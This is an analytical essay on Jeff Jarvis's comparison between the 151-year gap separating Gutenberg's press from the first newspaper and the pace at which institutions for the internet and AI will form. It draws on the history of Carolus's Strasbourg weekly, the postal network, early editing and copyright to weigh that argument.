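# Jeff Jarvis's argument from the delay between the printing press and the newspaper to slow institutional adaptation to AI

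## What does Jarvis conclude from the delay between the press and the newspaper?

Jeff Jarvis, an American journalist and emeritus professor of journalism at the City University of New York, concludes that the institutions of the internet and artificial intelligence (AI) have probably barely begun to form. An institution here is a lasting set of roles, rules or organisations that governs how people use a technology, and institutional lag is the time between the technology's arrival and the institution's. Jarvis has drawn on the history of print to make this argument since 2023. Johannes Gutenberg printed his Bible with movable type in Mainz, Germany, in about 1454. The first newspaper, a weekly that Johann Carolus printed in Strasbourg, is usually dated to about 1605, a century and a half later. Jarvis notes that printers in China and Korea had movable type before Gutenberg, but his argument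 concerns Europe.

Jarvis starts from the "Gutenberg parenthesis," an idea he took from Tom Pettitt, Lars Ole Sauerberg and Marianne Børch, three scholars at the University of Southern Denmark. The thesis is that the age of print, from about 1450 to about 2000, was an exception between two more conversational eras. Jarvis told *Publishers Weekly* in a 2023 interview that before Gutenberg, people passed information from mouth to mouth and changed it along the way, and that printers then fixed it in books. Online, text is becoming fluid again, and the parenthesis closes. Jarvis built a history of print around the idea in *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023). But the thesis doesn't include a timescale. Somebody could accept that print was an interlude and still think the next era will settle down within twenty years, so the argument from delay depends on the historical dates.

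### Counting in Gutenberg years

Jarvis gave the dates most fully to Robin Pomeroy, host of the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, at a 2023 summit on AI governance in San Francisco. He said Gutenberg belonged to the age before print and only wanted to automate the work of scribes. For fifty years, printers mostly mimicked manuscripts. Around 1500, books gained now-familiar features such as title pages, page numbers and indented paragraphs. By then the trade was struggling, with too much money invested and a market full of works by ancient authors, until Martin Luther gave printers something new to sell from 1517.

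Then, within a few years of 1600, several inventions appeared: Montaigne's essays, Cervantes's novel, a market for Shakespeare's plays in print, and the newspaper. Jarvis thinks it took that long for print to become so commonplace that people stopped seeing it as a technology and began to ask what they could do with it. Copyright, which he regards as the first business model for print, followed in Britain in 1710. The machinery hardly changed until after 1800, when printers acquired steam presses, wood-pulp paper, stereotyping (casting a whole page as one plate) and eventually typesetting machines.

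To place the present on this line, Jarvis counts the years since 1994, his date for the commercial web browser, and adds them to the 1450s. From 1454 to 1605 is 151 years. From 1994 to 2023 is 29 years, and 1454 plus 29 is 1483, which he rounds to "about 1480 in Gutenberg years". By 2026 the count has risen to 32, and the date to 1486. The same rule also runs forwards:

| Development in print | Jarvis's date | Years after 1454 | Same interval after 1994 |
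|---|---|---|---|
| The book's familiar form | about 1500 | 46 | 2040 |
| Newspaper, modern novel, essay | about 1605 | 151 | 2145 |
| Copyright by statute | 1710 | 256 | 2250 |
| New printing machinery | after 1800 | 346 or more | 2340 or later |

Jarvis understandably makes no forecast like those in the last column. The comparison with 1480 is a good reminder of how little anybody knew then, but using it as a timetable would put the arrival of the web's counterpart to the newspaper in 2145, which nobody has grounds to believe.

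The equivalent year also depends on the starting point. ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, went online in 1969. Counting from then puts 2026 at 1511 in Gutenberg years, just past the age in which books imitated manuscripts. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives 1458, when Gutenberg's Bible was only a few years old. The browser is a sensible marker for the popular internet, but the history of print gives no particular reason to choose it.

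### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The people who first used print could not foresee what it would become.
2. The institutions that made print trustworthy and profitable came generations later.
3. Users of the internet are about as early in its history as readers in 1480 were in the history of print, and AI is part of the same development.
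4. So the institutions for the internet and AI are still largely unformed, and society has time to shape them.

Jarvis supports the opening premise with a thought experiment, asking Pomeroy to imagine that the World Economic Forum had met in 1480 to discuss the disruption print would bring. The delegates would have had books that still looked handwritten, without page numbers or title pages, and no idea what people would do with the press. This is hard to dispute, since nobody there would have thought to discuss the essay or the newspaper.

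The problem is the third premise. A count of years shows only how much time has passed. Moving from "29 years in" to "as early as 1480" requires assuming that the internet develops at roughly the pace of print, which is the point in dispute. Jarvis acknowledges this. He told Pomeroy that his argument was probably "most vulnerable" on speed, because people keep telling him that change now comes faster.

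Jarvis also has some evidence that doesn't depend on counting years. In the Publishers Weekly interview, he pointed out that online magazines and newspapers are still recognisably magazines and newspapers, and that he had seen no invention to match those of Cervantes and Montaigne. This is a better argument than the comparison of dates because it is based on the condition of the medium itself. But it is one man's judgement from 2023, and it concerns the web more than AI.

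In the same interview, Jarvis cautioned that "history doesn't repeat itself. Nothing's deterministic here." He then concluded anyway that "we have time", and with it a responsibility to decide well. But if the internet need not follow print's timetable, that timetable does not guarantee the internet's users another century. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that early confidence about a medium has been wrong before and the present forms of the web may not last. That seems right, but we can't infer a number of years from it.

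Jarvis called the slowness of change both scary, because nobody knows how far it will go, and comforting. A long delay is not obviously comforting, though, since his own account of how Europe "figured out" print includes peasant wars and the Thirty Years' War.

Jarvis thinks the missing institutions are mainly those that find good work, support it and recommend it. He came to this view partly because he regrets his own work after the 2016 elections, when he raised a lot of money for projects against disinformation. He told Pomeroy he now thinks it was a mistake to concentrate only on the bad material. In 1470 the humanist Niccolò Perotti complained to the pope about a shoddy edition of Pliny. Jarvis reads the complaint as an early wish for editors and publishers, though others call it the first demand for censorship. Editors and publishers did eventually sort good print from bad, but Jarvis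 thinks they cannot cope with the amount of speech online.

Until someone invents a replacement, Jarvis expects people to rely on those whose reputations they know, as they did before print. He offers as a stopgap example the list of 600 COVID experts he compiled on Twitter at the start of the pandemic.

### From the web to AI

Jarvis's 2023 book, subtitled *The Age of Print and Its Lessons for the Age of the Internet*, is about the internet and data, and he extended the argument to AI later, in answer to a question. Pomeroy read him a line from the book saying, in effect, that we won't know what the net is until our descendants learn what can be done with it, and suggested that the same could be said of AI. "Absolutely, it's a continuum, I think," Jarvis answered. The delay for AI can be counted from 1994, the date used for the web, only if AI is a continuation of the web rather than a new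 technology with its own history.

Some historians would agree with Jarvis. In *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*, the writer Paul Graham Raven quotes Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance, who counts the personal computer, the internet, the mobile phone, social media and generative AI as one Gutenberg revolution. But she names the computer as that revolution, and the personal computer is older than the browser. Her continuum would therefore start well before 1994, which would put the present somewhat later in the revolution.

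Jarvis made the connection with AI more deliberately in "Gutenberg's lessons in the era of AI", an essay for Azeem Azhar's newsletter *Exponential View*. The long extract in (Roughly) Daily's *Nothing is so painful to the human mind as a great and sudden change* has the same timeline, including the 1480 date. In the interviews he stressed institutions that do not exist yet, but here he concentrates on existing ones, among them copyright, the idea of creativity as property, mass media and advertising, and says that they "are not forever". Generative AI is one of the things now challenging them, and people may reinvent or drop them as needed. This claim is easier to defend than the one about time because it requires only that these institutions had a beginning, which they did.

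In *Hot Type*, Jarvis (2026) turns from the printing press to the Linotype, which cast whole lines of type in metal and ended four centuries of setting letters by hand. He links the Gilded Age of Mark Twain, who lost his fortune on a rival machine, to the present age of AI barons. His parallels with AI are now mostly about abundance. In *Mark Twain warned us about AI over a century ago*, Jarvis (2026) likens the flood of cheap print that followed the Linotype to the flood of text from language models. The published summaries of two interviews about the book, The Futurists' *Mass Media and Artificial Intelligence with Jeff Jarvis* and keenon's *Citizen Twain*, also compare the Linotype's effects with AI's. Neither summary includes the 150-year delay or the claim that there is time.

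Jarvis has kept part of his older argument. In the abstract for a talk on 17 September 2026, he returned to the early years of print and wrote that titles and page numbers gave information a standard address for the first time (Jarvis, 2026). AI models break text into numerical tokens and lose that address, and he sees "no recapturing the standards of print". He asks instead for fair systems to credit and support the sources that AI draws on, which is a more specific missing institution than any he named in 2023.

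Institutions also responded much faster to the Linotype than to Gutenberg's press, with a new business model within seven years and an official study within fourteen. In *The Linotype and the Invention of Mass Media*, Jarvis (2026) dates the first working machine to July 1886, in the *New York Tribune*'s composing room, and counts 845 machines in 113 American newspapers by 1893. He told Pomeroy that publishers invented the ten-cent magazine that same year, sold at a loss and paid for by advertising. By 1900 a congressional commission was reporting on how the new machinery had affected printers' productivity.

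Comparing the Linotype with Gutenberg's press is not quite fair, because the Linotype entered an industry that already had publishers, editors, copyright law and steam presses. AI is also entering a world with established institutions, so the Linotype looks like the closer precedent, and it suggests a lag of years or decades. Jarvis does not draw this conclusion from his own figures.

### Study it, or regulate it?

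In 2023, Jarvis concluded from the delay that research should start at once and that people should not count on control. He told the World Economic Forum that it was hubristic to think that "we can control all of this", and he wanted would-be regulators to say first what they were trying to prevent. He thought research was already late. When the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein wrote *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), she found almost no earlier work on what print did to society, and Jarvis did not want to wait 500 years for similar work on the internet. He wanted historians, anthropologists and psychologists to take part alongside technologists. He still wanted such study in his 2026 piece on the Linotype, where he noted the work of the 1900 commission and wished that Congress were capable of doing the same for AI.

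Jarvis supported his doubts about control with a paper from RAND, an American research institute. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, James Dewar (1998) argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and networked computers the first true many-to-many medium, and that no change in between had been as dramatic. The important effects of print took more than 100 years to become clear, and the largest were unintended. Erasmus wanted to correct the text of the Bible and Copernicus wanted to repair an ancient astronomy, but their work helped bring about the Reformation and a new picture of the universe. Computer networks were already having unintended effects by 1998. ARPANET was built to share computing power over a distance, but by its second year users had turned it into an electronic mail service. Dewar concluded that if the consequences that matter are unplanned,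 a society should reach them as quickly as possible by experimenting, and leave the internet unregulated meanwhile.

Dewar argues against regulation by comparing countries. Islamic empires suppressed the press until the nineteenth century and fell behind Europe. Within Europe, Catholic censorship of Copernicus caused trouble for printers, while Dutch Protestants kept printing the new science. The comparison covers few cases, and the countries differed in many ways besides their treatment of printers. Dewar also reports that China, where movable type began, was held back by its thousands of characters and its watery inks, neither of which was a matter of policy. He acknowledges that the paper was four weeks' work and "speculation of the highest order", and he thinks it unwarranted to conclude that the network era will progress as the print era did.

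Dewar supports Jarvis's argument less than he first appears to. He expected the full effects of networks to emerge in only decades, because "things happen more quickly these days". Because schools and governments move slowly, he also worried that unintended consequences might overrun them as they had overrun the Catholic Church, and he saw this as a reason to hurry.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, uses the same history to argue for oversight. In Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), he agrees that nobody can control the technology now that thousands of open models are in circulation, just as nobody could recall the press once every major European city had printers. He wants governments to supervise its effects instead. He argues that existing law can deal with old abuses that AI makes easier, such as fraud and discrimination in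 hiring, but that digital platforms need new rules on privacy, competition and online safety. For unforeseen effects, he wants new expert agencies, set up in advance and able to act as fast as AI does.

Jarvis and Wheeler agree that a medium's secondary effects matter most and are hard to predict, but they disagree about what a government should do while it cannot predict them. Wheeler cites Pope Leo X, who in 1515 forbade the publication of any book without the Church's approval, as a clumsy case of regulating output when the technology was out of reach. The example does not help Wheeler much, since Luther began his revolt two years later and printers spread it. The decree is also awkward for Jarvis, because it shows that at least one body was trying to govern print 61 years after the Gutenberg Bible and 90 years before the newspaper, long before the rush of invention he places around 1600.

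Others have also been sceptical of the book. *Spreadsheet Selves* recounts an October 2025 talk at the University of the Basque Country, "Against The Gutenberg Parenthesis", in which the speaker set out to puncture the book's "techno-boosterist balloon". The charge of boosterism fits Jarvis's hopeful 2023 interviews better than *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (Jarvis, 2026), which attacks the leaders of the AI industry and limits the future worth arguing about to next month, next year or "maybe next generation". Houman Barekat, reviewing the book in the *Guardian*, doubted that governments and industry would cooperate in the way Jarvis hopes. Jarvis himself told Pomeroy only that society can mould the new technologies, "not that we will".

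## Was the first newspaper printed in 1605, and why not sooner?

The 1605 date is sound for Europe, though it comes from a petition rather than a surviving copy of the newspaper. Carolus's weekly, the *Relation*, appeared in Strasbourg, then a free city of the Holy Roman Empire, and no copy from before 1609 survives. The historian Julius Otto Opel found most of the 1609 issues in Heidelberg's university library in 1876, and for more than a century nobody could prove that the paper had started earlier.

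In the first issue of 1609, Carolus told his readers that he meant to go on issuing his regular *avisa*, as he had for several years. But people also used that word for handwritten news sheets, so the remark didn't show that the earlier issues were printed. In 1987 Martin Welke and George Kintz found a petition from Carolus among uncatalogued papers in the Strasbourg city archive. Johannes Weber (1992) published the text and dated it in *»Unterthenige Supplication Johann Caroli / Buchtruckers«*. In the petition, Carolus told the city council that he had been printing the weekly news for some weeks, "and now for the twelfth time". An archivist had guessed that the undated petition was from 1607, but the council's minutes record its answer on 21 December 1605. The council met several times a week and dealt with petitions promptly, so Weber counts back twelve issues from then and concludes that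 printing began in early October.

What Carolus says about himself in his petition is more credible than such claims usually are, because the people he was writing to could easily check it. He worked in their city and offered to send their chancery four copies of every issue. Wolfgang Behringer (2007), in *La »révolution des communications« au début des temps modernes*, cites further evidence, an August 1608 letter to the court of Palatinate-Neuburg in which a news agent, Hans Müller, mentions the regular newspaper printed at Strasbourg. Nobody knows what the first issues looked like, or whether Carolus managed to publish one every week between 1605 and 1609.

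### What Carolus asked for

Carolus wanted the council to forbid every other printer and bookseller in Strasbourg to deal in the weekly news for ten years, under threat of a fine. He had paid a high price for his press, and he argued that starting any enterprise, however small, is the hardest part. He also warned that competitors would add things to outdo one another until the news was confused and false, whereas he printed the reports exactly as they reached him. He did not ask for control of news that arrived outside the weekly delivery, so other printers could still have sold pamphlets about a battle or a flood.

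In September 1604 the council had granted him a similar ten-year monopoly on a small book of psalms, gospels and prayers. This time it refused and did not record a reason in the minutes. Weber wonders whether the councillors were tired of his requests, or uneasy about political news reaching a rougher public. He thinks the most likely reason is that men trained in commerce did not want to create a monopoly. If politics had worried them, they would probably have banned the printing altogether, but they let it continue.

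By his own account, Carolus was already printing his newsletters when he asked the council for a monopoly to keep others out. So the first newspaper did not have to wait for legal protection, and it survived without any. The historian Andrew Pettegree gives a different order of events in his article *The Birth of the Newspaper*, in which Carolus offers to start printing if the council grants him a monopoly.

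### Which publication was first?

Press historians usually require a newspaper to be public, regular, current and varied in subject. By 1600 European readers could get any of these qualities, but no printed publication offered all four.

| Publication | Began | Public | Regular | Current | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News pamphlets | late 1400s | yes | no | yes | seldom |
| Manuscript newsletters | 1500s | to subscribers | weekly | yes | yes |
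| Trade-fair reports, Cologne | 1583 | yes | half-yearly from 1588 | no | yes |
| *Mercurius Gallobelgicus*, Cologne | 1594 | to readers of Latin | half-yearly | no | yes |
| *Annus Christi*, Rorschach | 1597 | yes | monthly | partly | yes |
| *Relation*, Strasbourg | 1605 | yes | weekly | yes | yes |
| *Avisa*, Wolfenbüttel | 1609 | yes | weekly | yes | yes |
| *Courante*, Amsterdam | 1618 | yes | about weekly | yes | yes |

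The trade-fair reports were books of recent news, which publishers sold at the great fairs of Frankfurt and Leipzig. A buyer could learn of an event six months late. The weekly *Relation*, by contrast, normally filled four pages, and Carolus would run to five or six to fit all the week's news. Walter Schäfer, in *Straßburg, Heimat der ersten gedruckten Zeitung deutscher Sprache*, reproduces a sample from 1609 in which a dispute between France and the Habsburgs appears beside a boat accident on the Tiber, a Spanish betrothal and the price of grain in Rome. Carolus printed the items as they came in, without ranking them.

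It is less certain whether the *Relation* was public in its first weeks. Weber thinks Carolus at first sent the printed sheets to the same gentlemen who had been buying his handwritten ones. But he could supply many more people with print, and by 1619 one of his subscribers was an eighteen-year-old student, the future satirist Johann Michael Moscherosch. Schäfer warns that Moscherosch was probably not a typical reader.

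Weber rejects some historians' older explanation that the newspaper came from a steady shortening of the interval between issues, from half-yearly to monthly to weekly, though the dates in the table seem to fit it. The fair reports and the monthly used the same handwritten newsletters as Carolus, but he copied the newsletters directly and took nothing from the slower publications. Weber also found no support for an old claim that Nicolaus Kalt had printed a newspaper in Konstanz in 1600.

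Stanley Morison, an English historian of printing, disputed on other grounds that the *Relation* was the first newspaper. According to History of Information's *Johan Carolus's "Relation," the First Printed European Newspaper or Newsbook*, he classed it as a newsbook because Carolus printed it like a book, in a small format with a single wide column of text. By that definition, the first newspaper is the Amsterdam *Courante* of 1618, and no German, English, French or Italian weekly of the next three decades qualifies. The definition is reasonable for a history of page design but a poor guide to when people could first buy regular printed news. Using it would lengthen the delay only from 151 years to 164.

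East Asia has stronger claims. Chinese governments circulated court bulletins for centuries, at first handwritten and for officials, and private printers in Beijing were producing news sheets by the late sixteenth century. In Seoul in 1577, a group of men got official permission to print the Korean court gazette, which clerks had until then copied by hand, and sold it to subscribers. King Seonjo was furious when he found out, closed the business within months and had those responsible punished. The Korean gazette was regular, current and on sale, but its claim is weakest on variety because it mainly covered court business. It is therefore safest to call Carolus's paper the first newspaper in Europe. The Korean case also shows that an early newspaper could fail because a ruler objected, even where printers had known movable type for at least two hundred years.

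### Printed news before the newspaper

European printers were publishing news well before 1605. Columbus's letter about his first voyage was in print in Barcelona in 1493, 39 years after the Gutenberg Bible, and printers in other countries soon copied it. Pettegree (2014), in *The Invention of News*, dates the birth of news as a commercial commodity to between 1450 and 1530. When printers looked for new markets in the sixteenth century, they found that cheap pamphlets about battles, disasters and murders sold very well.

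These pamphlets suited their readers better than newspapers later did. A pamphlet usually came out after an event was over, so it could tell the whole story, explain the causes and draw a moral. Pamphlets were also often partisan. Printers who wanted to stay in business reported their own prince's victories and kept quiet about his defeats.

That didn't help a merchant decide whether to send goods down a particular road. Merchants relied on handwritten newsletters, which Italians called *avvisi*. The first sellers worked in Italian cities in the sixteenth century and offered powerful clients a short, sober weekly briefing with reports from many places. The most successful ran shops where scribes produced several dozen copies a week. Rulers often subscribed to more than one newsletter.

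A collection of such newsletters that belonged to two brothers of the Fugger family, merchants in Augsburg, covers 1568 to 1605 and runs to about 19,500 leaves. Steinsieck (2013) argues that these newsletters were more than forerunners of the printed newspaper. That seems right, since they already came out weekly and covered the same mixture of subjects, and lacked only print and a large public.

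### How a newsletter became a newspaper

Carolus, a pastor's son, had trained as a bookbinder and become a citizen of Strasbourg by marriage in 1599. By the time of his petition he was buying weekly news reports and recovering the cost by copying them out for "several gentlemen", who paid him a yearly fee. This was by then an ordinary trade in the larger German towns, where newsletter writers bought reports that came by post from different cities, put them together and sold copies to a fixed list of customers.

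Some time before September 1604, Carolus bought the printing shop of the late Tobias Jobin and moved it into his house. Copying his newsletter by hand was slow, so in the autumn of 1605 he began to set it in type. Printing it was still a nuisance, because each week he had to take other work off the press to make room. He told the council that he printed it only to save time.

Weber calls the move from copying by hand to copying by machine a rather small technical step, and the content of the newsletter did not change. Weber suspects that Carolus may have seen the chance of a much larger circulation only after he had started, which would explain why he asked for a monopoly twelve issues later and not at the outset.

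The saving also depended on the number of copies. Setting four pages of type takes as long for fifteen copies as for three hundred. Weber cites an estimate that the newsletter writers of Augsburg had only 10 to 15 subscribers each, few enough for one person to copy by hand. A writer with so few subscribers had little reason to use a press, and even less to buy one. Carolus already had a press for other work, so, as Behringer points out, printing was cheaper for him than paying copyists.

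### Waiting for the post

A weekly newspaper also needs fresh news every week, which a printer cannot produce himself. Behringer therefore looks for the newspaper's origin in the postal system rather than in the invention of printing.

The system began with relays of riders, who handed letters on at fixed stations so the mail could keep moving day and night. Milan had such relays from the 1380s. In 1490 Maximilian I, the future emperor, hired the Taxis family from Bergamo to build a similar line for the Habsburgs, and letters were soon travelling from Brussels to Innsbruck in five days. The Habsburgs paid badly, so the Taxis opened the service to merchants, cities and private customers for a fee. By the late 1530s a rider left on the main route between Antwerp and Venice on the same day every week.

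News began to arrive regularly after postal riders began to keep a regular schedule. Behringer finds collections of handwritten newsletters from the 1540s and paid correspondents in fixed places from the 1560s. In the Fugger collection, reports from a given city always arrived on the same weekday, and nearly all came from cities with an imperial post office. The *Relation* had the same weekly pattern. Its Venetian reports from January 1609 are dated the 2nd, 9th, 16th, 23rd and 30th. Of the 352 reports Behringer counts for that year, 320 came from Cologne, Rome, Venice, Vienna and Prague.

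The post improved unevenly between the 1530s and 1605. *European Postal Networks*, by Schobesberger, Arblaster and colleagues, describes how the Taxis system collapsed in 1577, after Spanish bankruptcies and the Dutch revolt, leaving cities and merchants to rely on their own couriers. Emperor Rudolf II restored the system in the 1590s and declared the post an imperial monopoly in 1597. A post office opened in Frankfurt in 1598. Strasbourg was connected by a weekly ride to the post office at Rheinhausen, and in February 1601 a magistrate had to order two quarrelling operators to run it jointly. Behringer thinks that after this it was probably only a matter of time before someone printed weekly news.

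The postal explanation is convincing but incomplete. Schobesberger and colleagues also treat predictable public posts as a precondition for a periodic press, although they call this a working assumption. But the weekly post was more than sixty years old when Carolus started printing, so it may have been necessary for the newspaper without being enough to cause it.

Most founders of seventeenth-century German newspapers were printers and publishers like Carolus. The post brought them the news, but they had to decide to print it. Kaspar Stieler, an early writer on the press who had married a postmaster's daughter, claimed in 1695 that newspapers had begun in the post-houses and that postmasters alone should publish them. But in *Post, Zeitung und Reichsverfassung*, Behringer calculates that postmasters founded at most 10 to 15 per cent of the roughly 200 German newspapers known from that century.

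### How much of the delay was slow adaptation?

For roughly the first 85 of the 151 years, Europe's main cities had no weekly public post between them, so a printer who thought of a weekly newspaper in 1480 could not have filled it with foreign news. Printers were certainly slow to experiment in that period, but if they had been quicker, the news pamphlet would have appeared earlier and the newspaper would still have appeared when it did.

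The remaining 65 years or so are harder to explain. By the 1540s Europe had weekly riders, handwritten newsletters and plenty of presses, but as far as anyone knows nobody there printed a newsletter every week. The postal crisis accounts for perhaps twenty of those years, which leaves about 45 in which somebody might have done what Carolus did. Perhaps printers and newsletter writers failed to see the possibility, which would be the kind of slow adaptation Jarvis has in mind. Or perhaps they had no good reason to try, because few people wanted weekly news and those who did already had a good service.

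Italy's experience favours the second explanation. Italian cities had the oldest postal services, the first commercial newsletters and a large printing trade. If only the idea had been missing, Italians should have adopted the newspaper as soon as they saw German ones. Yet Pettegree notes that Italy was late to adopt it. Newsletters still worked there, and in many parts of Europe they prospered well into the second half of the eighteenth century.

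The newspaper was not an obvious improvement for most readers either. Pettegree describes early newspapers as a string of bare reports, each a sentence or two long, with no headlines or explanation and the most important seldom at the top. A reader might learn that the Duke of Sessa had arrived in Florence, but not who he was or why it mattered. Many early newspapers lost money and soon closed. Jan Hillgaertner, who examined some 8,000 surviving issues for a thesis on the German newspaper, finds that the basic problems were economic: raising capital, distributing copies and collecting subscriptions. Publishers also needed a steady supply of news. Even at mid-century, he writes, manuscript newsletters were still the benchmark for accuracy.

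Newspaper printing had probably begun by 1605 because there were more customers for news. Pettegree links the newspaper to the growth of government, which greatly increased the number of people who had to keep up with events. Once a newsletter had too many subscribers to copy by hand, printing it was worth the trouble. This fits Carolus's complaint about slow copying, although nobody knows how many subscribers he had.

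Carolus adapted quickly. He owned the press by September 1604 and was printing the news about a year later. Others followed at Wolfenbüttel in 1609, Basel in 1610 and Frankfurt in 1615, and over twenty German towns had founded newspapers within thirty years. Carolus is only one man, and somebody else might have combined the two trades decades earlier. But even if slow adaptation to the press caused all 45 doubtful years, it would account for less than a third of the delay. The rest was mostly a wait for a reliable post. The true share of slow adaptation is probably smaller, because a shortage of subscribers also explains some of those 45 years.

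The post was also an institution, so waiting for it was still a form of institutional lag. But rulers and merchants built it to move letters, and they would have needed it even if Gutenberg had never printed anything. The newspaper appeared about 225 years after the riders of Milan and eight years after Rudolf II's decree of 1597.

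## How long did editing, copyright and a working book trade take to form?

Newspapers could not develop until there was a regular post, but printers had editors almost from the start. By 1470, sixteen years after the Gutenberg Bible, scholars in Rome were already accusing one another of bad editing. One of them was Niccolò Perotti, whose complaint about an edition of Pliny is part of Jarvis's case.

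### Perotti's complaint

Perotti was attacking Giovanni Andrea Bussi, a bishop who prepared texts for Conrad Sweynheym and Arnold Pannartz, two German printers in Rome. Bussi worked fast. Torch (2024) estimates in *Living in a World of Words* that he took the second half of Pliny's *Natural History*, an ancient Roman encyclopaedia, from manuscript to print in four months. He had two weeks for another volume, which left no time to write his usual preface.

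According to the historian Martin Davies, quoted in History of Information's *Niccolò Perotti Makes the First Call for Press Censorship*, Perotti had thought printing a priceless gift to mankind until he saw Bussi's Pliny and realised that men of little learning could now publish hundreds of copies of whatever they liked. He wanted the pope to appoint a competent scholar to supervise the texts printed at Rome, and he had himself in mind. He also disliked the prefaces, and wrote that putting one beside a classical text was like putting a sewer next to an altar.

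Some details of the usual story are wrong. Perotti addressed the letter to Francesco Guarneri, a scholar close to the pope's nephew, not to the pope. History of Information dates the letter to 1471, but the historian John Monfasani puts it before August 1470, according to the Bodleian Library's catalogue TEXT-inc. The book that offended Perotti was a Latin edition of Pliny, who wrote in Latin, not "a bad translation", as Jarvis told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023. Mistranslated Greek phrases were only one of the edition's faults.

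In the same interview, Jarvis said that Perotti "wasn't seeking censorship" but was anticipating the institutions of editing and publishing. Monfasani (1988), in *The First Call for Press Censorship*, partly supports this. He calls the proposal censorship and places it nearly a decade before the earliest known cases, at Cologne in 1478 and 1479. But he adds that it had "absolutely nothing at all to do with religion, morals, or politics". Perotti was worried about the quality of the text, as Jarvis thinks.

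The word "anticipating" is a problem because Perotti was complaining about an existing editor, Bussi. Bussi was not the only editor in Rome. Giannantonio Campano was preparing texts for rival printers, and Monfasani lists six editions with Campano's prefaces between late 1469 and 1471. Perotti wanted someone with authority over the editors. The closest match came in Venice in 1515, when the government made Andrea Navagero responsible for revising books. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents with commentaries, the main aim was to give Venetian printers correct editions that would sell.

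Perotti himself edited Pliny for the same two printers in 1473, after Bussi had left to run the papal library. Another humanist, Domizio Calderini, accused him of corrupting the text in 275 places and spreading the errors through 400 copies.

Publishers were also at work by then. Monfasani follows the career of Antonio Moreto, a bookseller in Venice. In 1474 Moreto persuaded a scholar to correct a commentary that the Roman printers had botched. In 1480 he was sending priced lists of books to an agent in Padua, and in 1507 he joined a company that would put its own mark on all its books. He also reprinted other people's letters, falsely naming himself as the recipient. The rest of his work was recognisably a publisher's, and he was doing it twenty years after the Gutenberg Bible.

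### An older craft than printing

Correctors, the scholars whom printers employed to prepare texts and check proofs, inherited much of their work from the manuscript trade. Grafton (2022) describes how fifteenth-century Italian authors, afraid of being mocked for bad Latin, sent new works to learned friends before stationers copied them for sale. Poggio Bracciolini waited two months for Niccolò Niccoli's opinion of his dialogues on avarice, and Niccoli criticized both their style and their content. Campano was famous for this sort of correction before he worked for any printer. Pope Pius II let Campano cut and amend his memoirs, and Campano also added a poem of his own. Richardson (1994), in *Print Culture in Renaissance Italy*, likewise finds that the natural model for editors of printed books was the people who copied and adapted manuscripts.

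Printing added the proof sheet. One from 1475 survives from Peter Schöffer's shop in Mainz, and its margins contain the deletion sign that proofreaders still use. In the same year Petrus Negri threatened to bring before the bishop's court anyone who reprinted his theological treatise inaccurately, without a properly trained corrector, so he evidently expected printers to have one.

By 1577 the Basel scholar Theodor Zwinger had drawn a chart of a printing house in which correctors read every leaf three times. Correctors also wrote blurbs, compiled indexes and repaired authors' punctuation, and in Venice they introduced the semicolon. Printers paid them less than the best typesetters and pressmen. One corrector at the Plantin press in Antwerp became "discontented" and left in 1593 after thirteen years.

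Readers took longer to notice editors' work, and good editing became a selling point only about fifty years after Gutenberg. Richardson describes an edition of Dante printed at Venice in 1477 that names its corrector, Cristoforo Berardi, only in a sonnet on the last page. In 1500 a Venetian printer advertised Petrarch's poems on the first page as "newly corrected", and in 1508 another put the editor's name on the title page. Richardson attributes this to growing competition between editions of Petrarch.

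Choosing a different sign of maturity can give a much longer delay. Jerome Hornschuch published the first manual for correctors in 1608, 154 years after the Gutenberg Bible and almost exactly when the first newspaper appeared. But people had been doing the job it described for well over a century.

Jarvis has a better case if he means reliable editing, because employing an editor did not guarantee a good text. According to the title page of Erasmus's 1515 edition of Seneca, he had corrected every error, or at least a great many. But Erasmus was away from Basel during the printing, the staff corrector could not cope, and the print shop introduced some of the worst mistakes. Erasmus did not publish a new edition until 1529. Trustworthy print did come later than editors, but nobody can date it to a particular year, as they can the first newspaper (1605) or the first copyright statute (1710).

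### From a monopoly on printing to a right in texts

Copyright took longer to develop, though printers sought legal protection early. On 18 September 1469 the Venetian government gave Johannes of Speyer, the city's first printer, the sole right to print there for five years. This privilege protected his investment in a new industry, not authors or any particular text. He died within months, the monopoly lapsed, and Venice then left the trade almost uncontrolled. Primary Sources on Copyright treats this freedom to compete as one reason the city was such a good place for printing to develop.

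Later privileges covered particular books. Among the earliest recipients was an author, the historian Marcantonio Sabellico, to whom Venice gave control over the printing of his history of the city in 1486. But printers and booksellers could also obtain privileges for texts they had not written. In October 1498 Moreto secured privileges for a long list of books that included translations of Aristotle and the ancient Greek historian Polybius.

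Privileges were not much use against determined pirates. Aldus Manutius, the leading scholar-printer in Venice, complained repeatedly about counterfeiters between 1502 and 1507, when, as Primary Sources on Copyright notes, there was no established way to prosecute them. In 1545 the Venetian authorities forbade printers to publish a work without proof that the author or their heirs had agreed. This general rule favoured authors 165 years before the British statute, although it gave them a veto over publication rather than a property they could sell. Elsewhere printers still had to ask for protection case by case, as Carolus did in Strasbourg in 1605.

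In England, the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers and booksellers, received a royal charter in 1557. The Crown wanted help policing the press and in return gave the members control of most printing. A member who entered a title in the company's register owned the "copy" with no time limit and could sell it or leave it to an heir. Authors were usually outside the company and sold their manuscripts outright. The system depended on licensing laws that Parliament allowed to lapse in 1695, and the booksellers then campaigned for a replacement.

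The Statute of Anne took effect in April 1710. It gave the author of a new book, or whoever had bought the rights, the exclusive right to print it for fourteen years. If the author was still alive at the end of that term, the right returned to the author for another fourteen years. Owners of the rights to existing books got twenty-one years.

In *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (January 2024), Jarvis says that Parliament passed the statute "at the demand of booksellers and publishers", to make creativity a tradeable asset rather than to protect creators. He is right about who demanded it, and booksellers remained the main beneficiaries because most authors kept selling them their rights. But the booksellers had wanted Parliament to confirm that their rights were permanent. Parliament instead granted temporary rights, let people outside the Stationers' guild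 own them and named authors as the first holders. The statute also did not create the market, since the guild's members had already been trading rights to print books for about 150 years.

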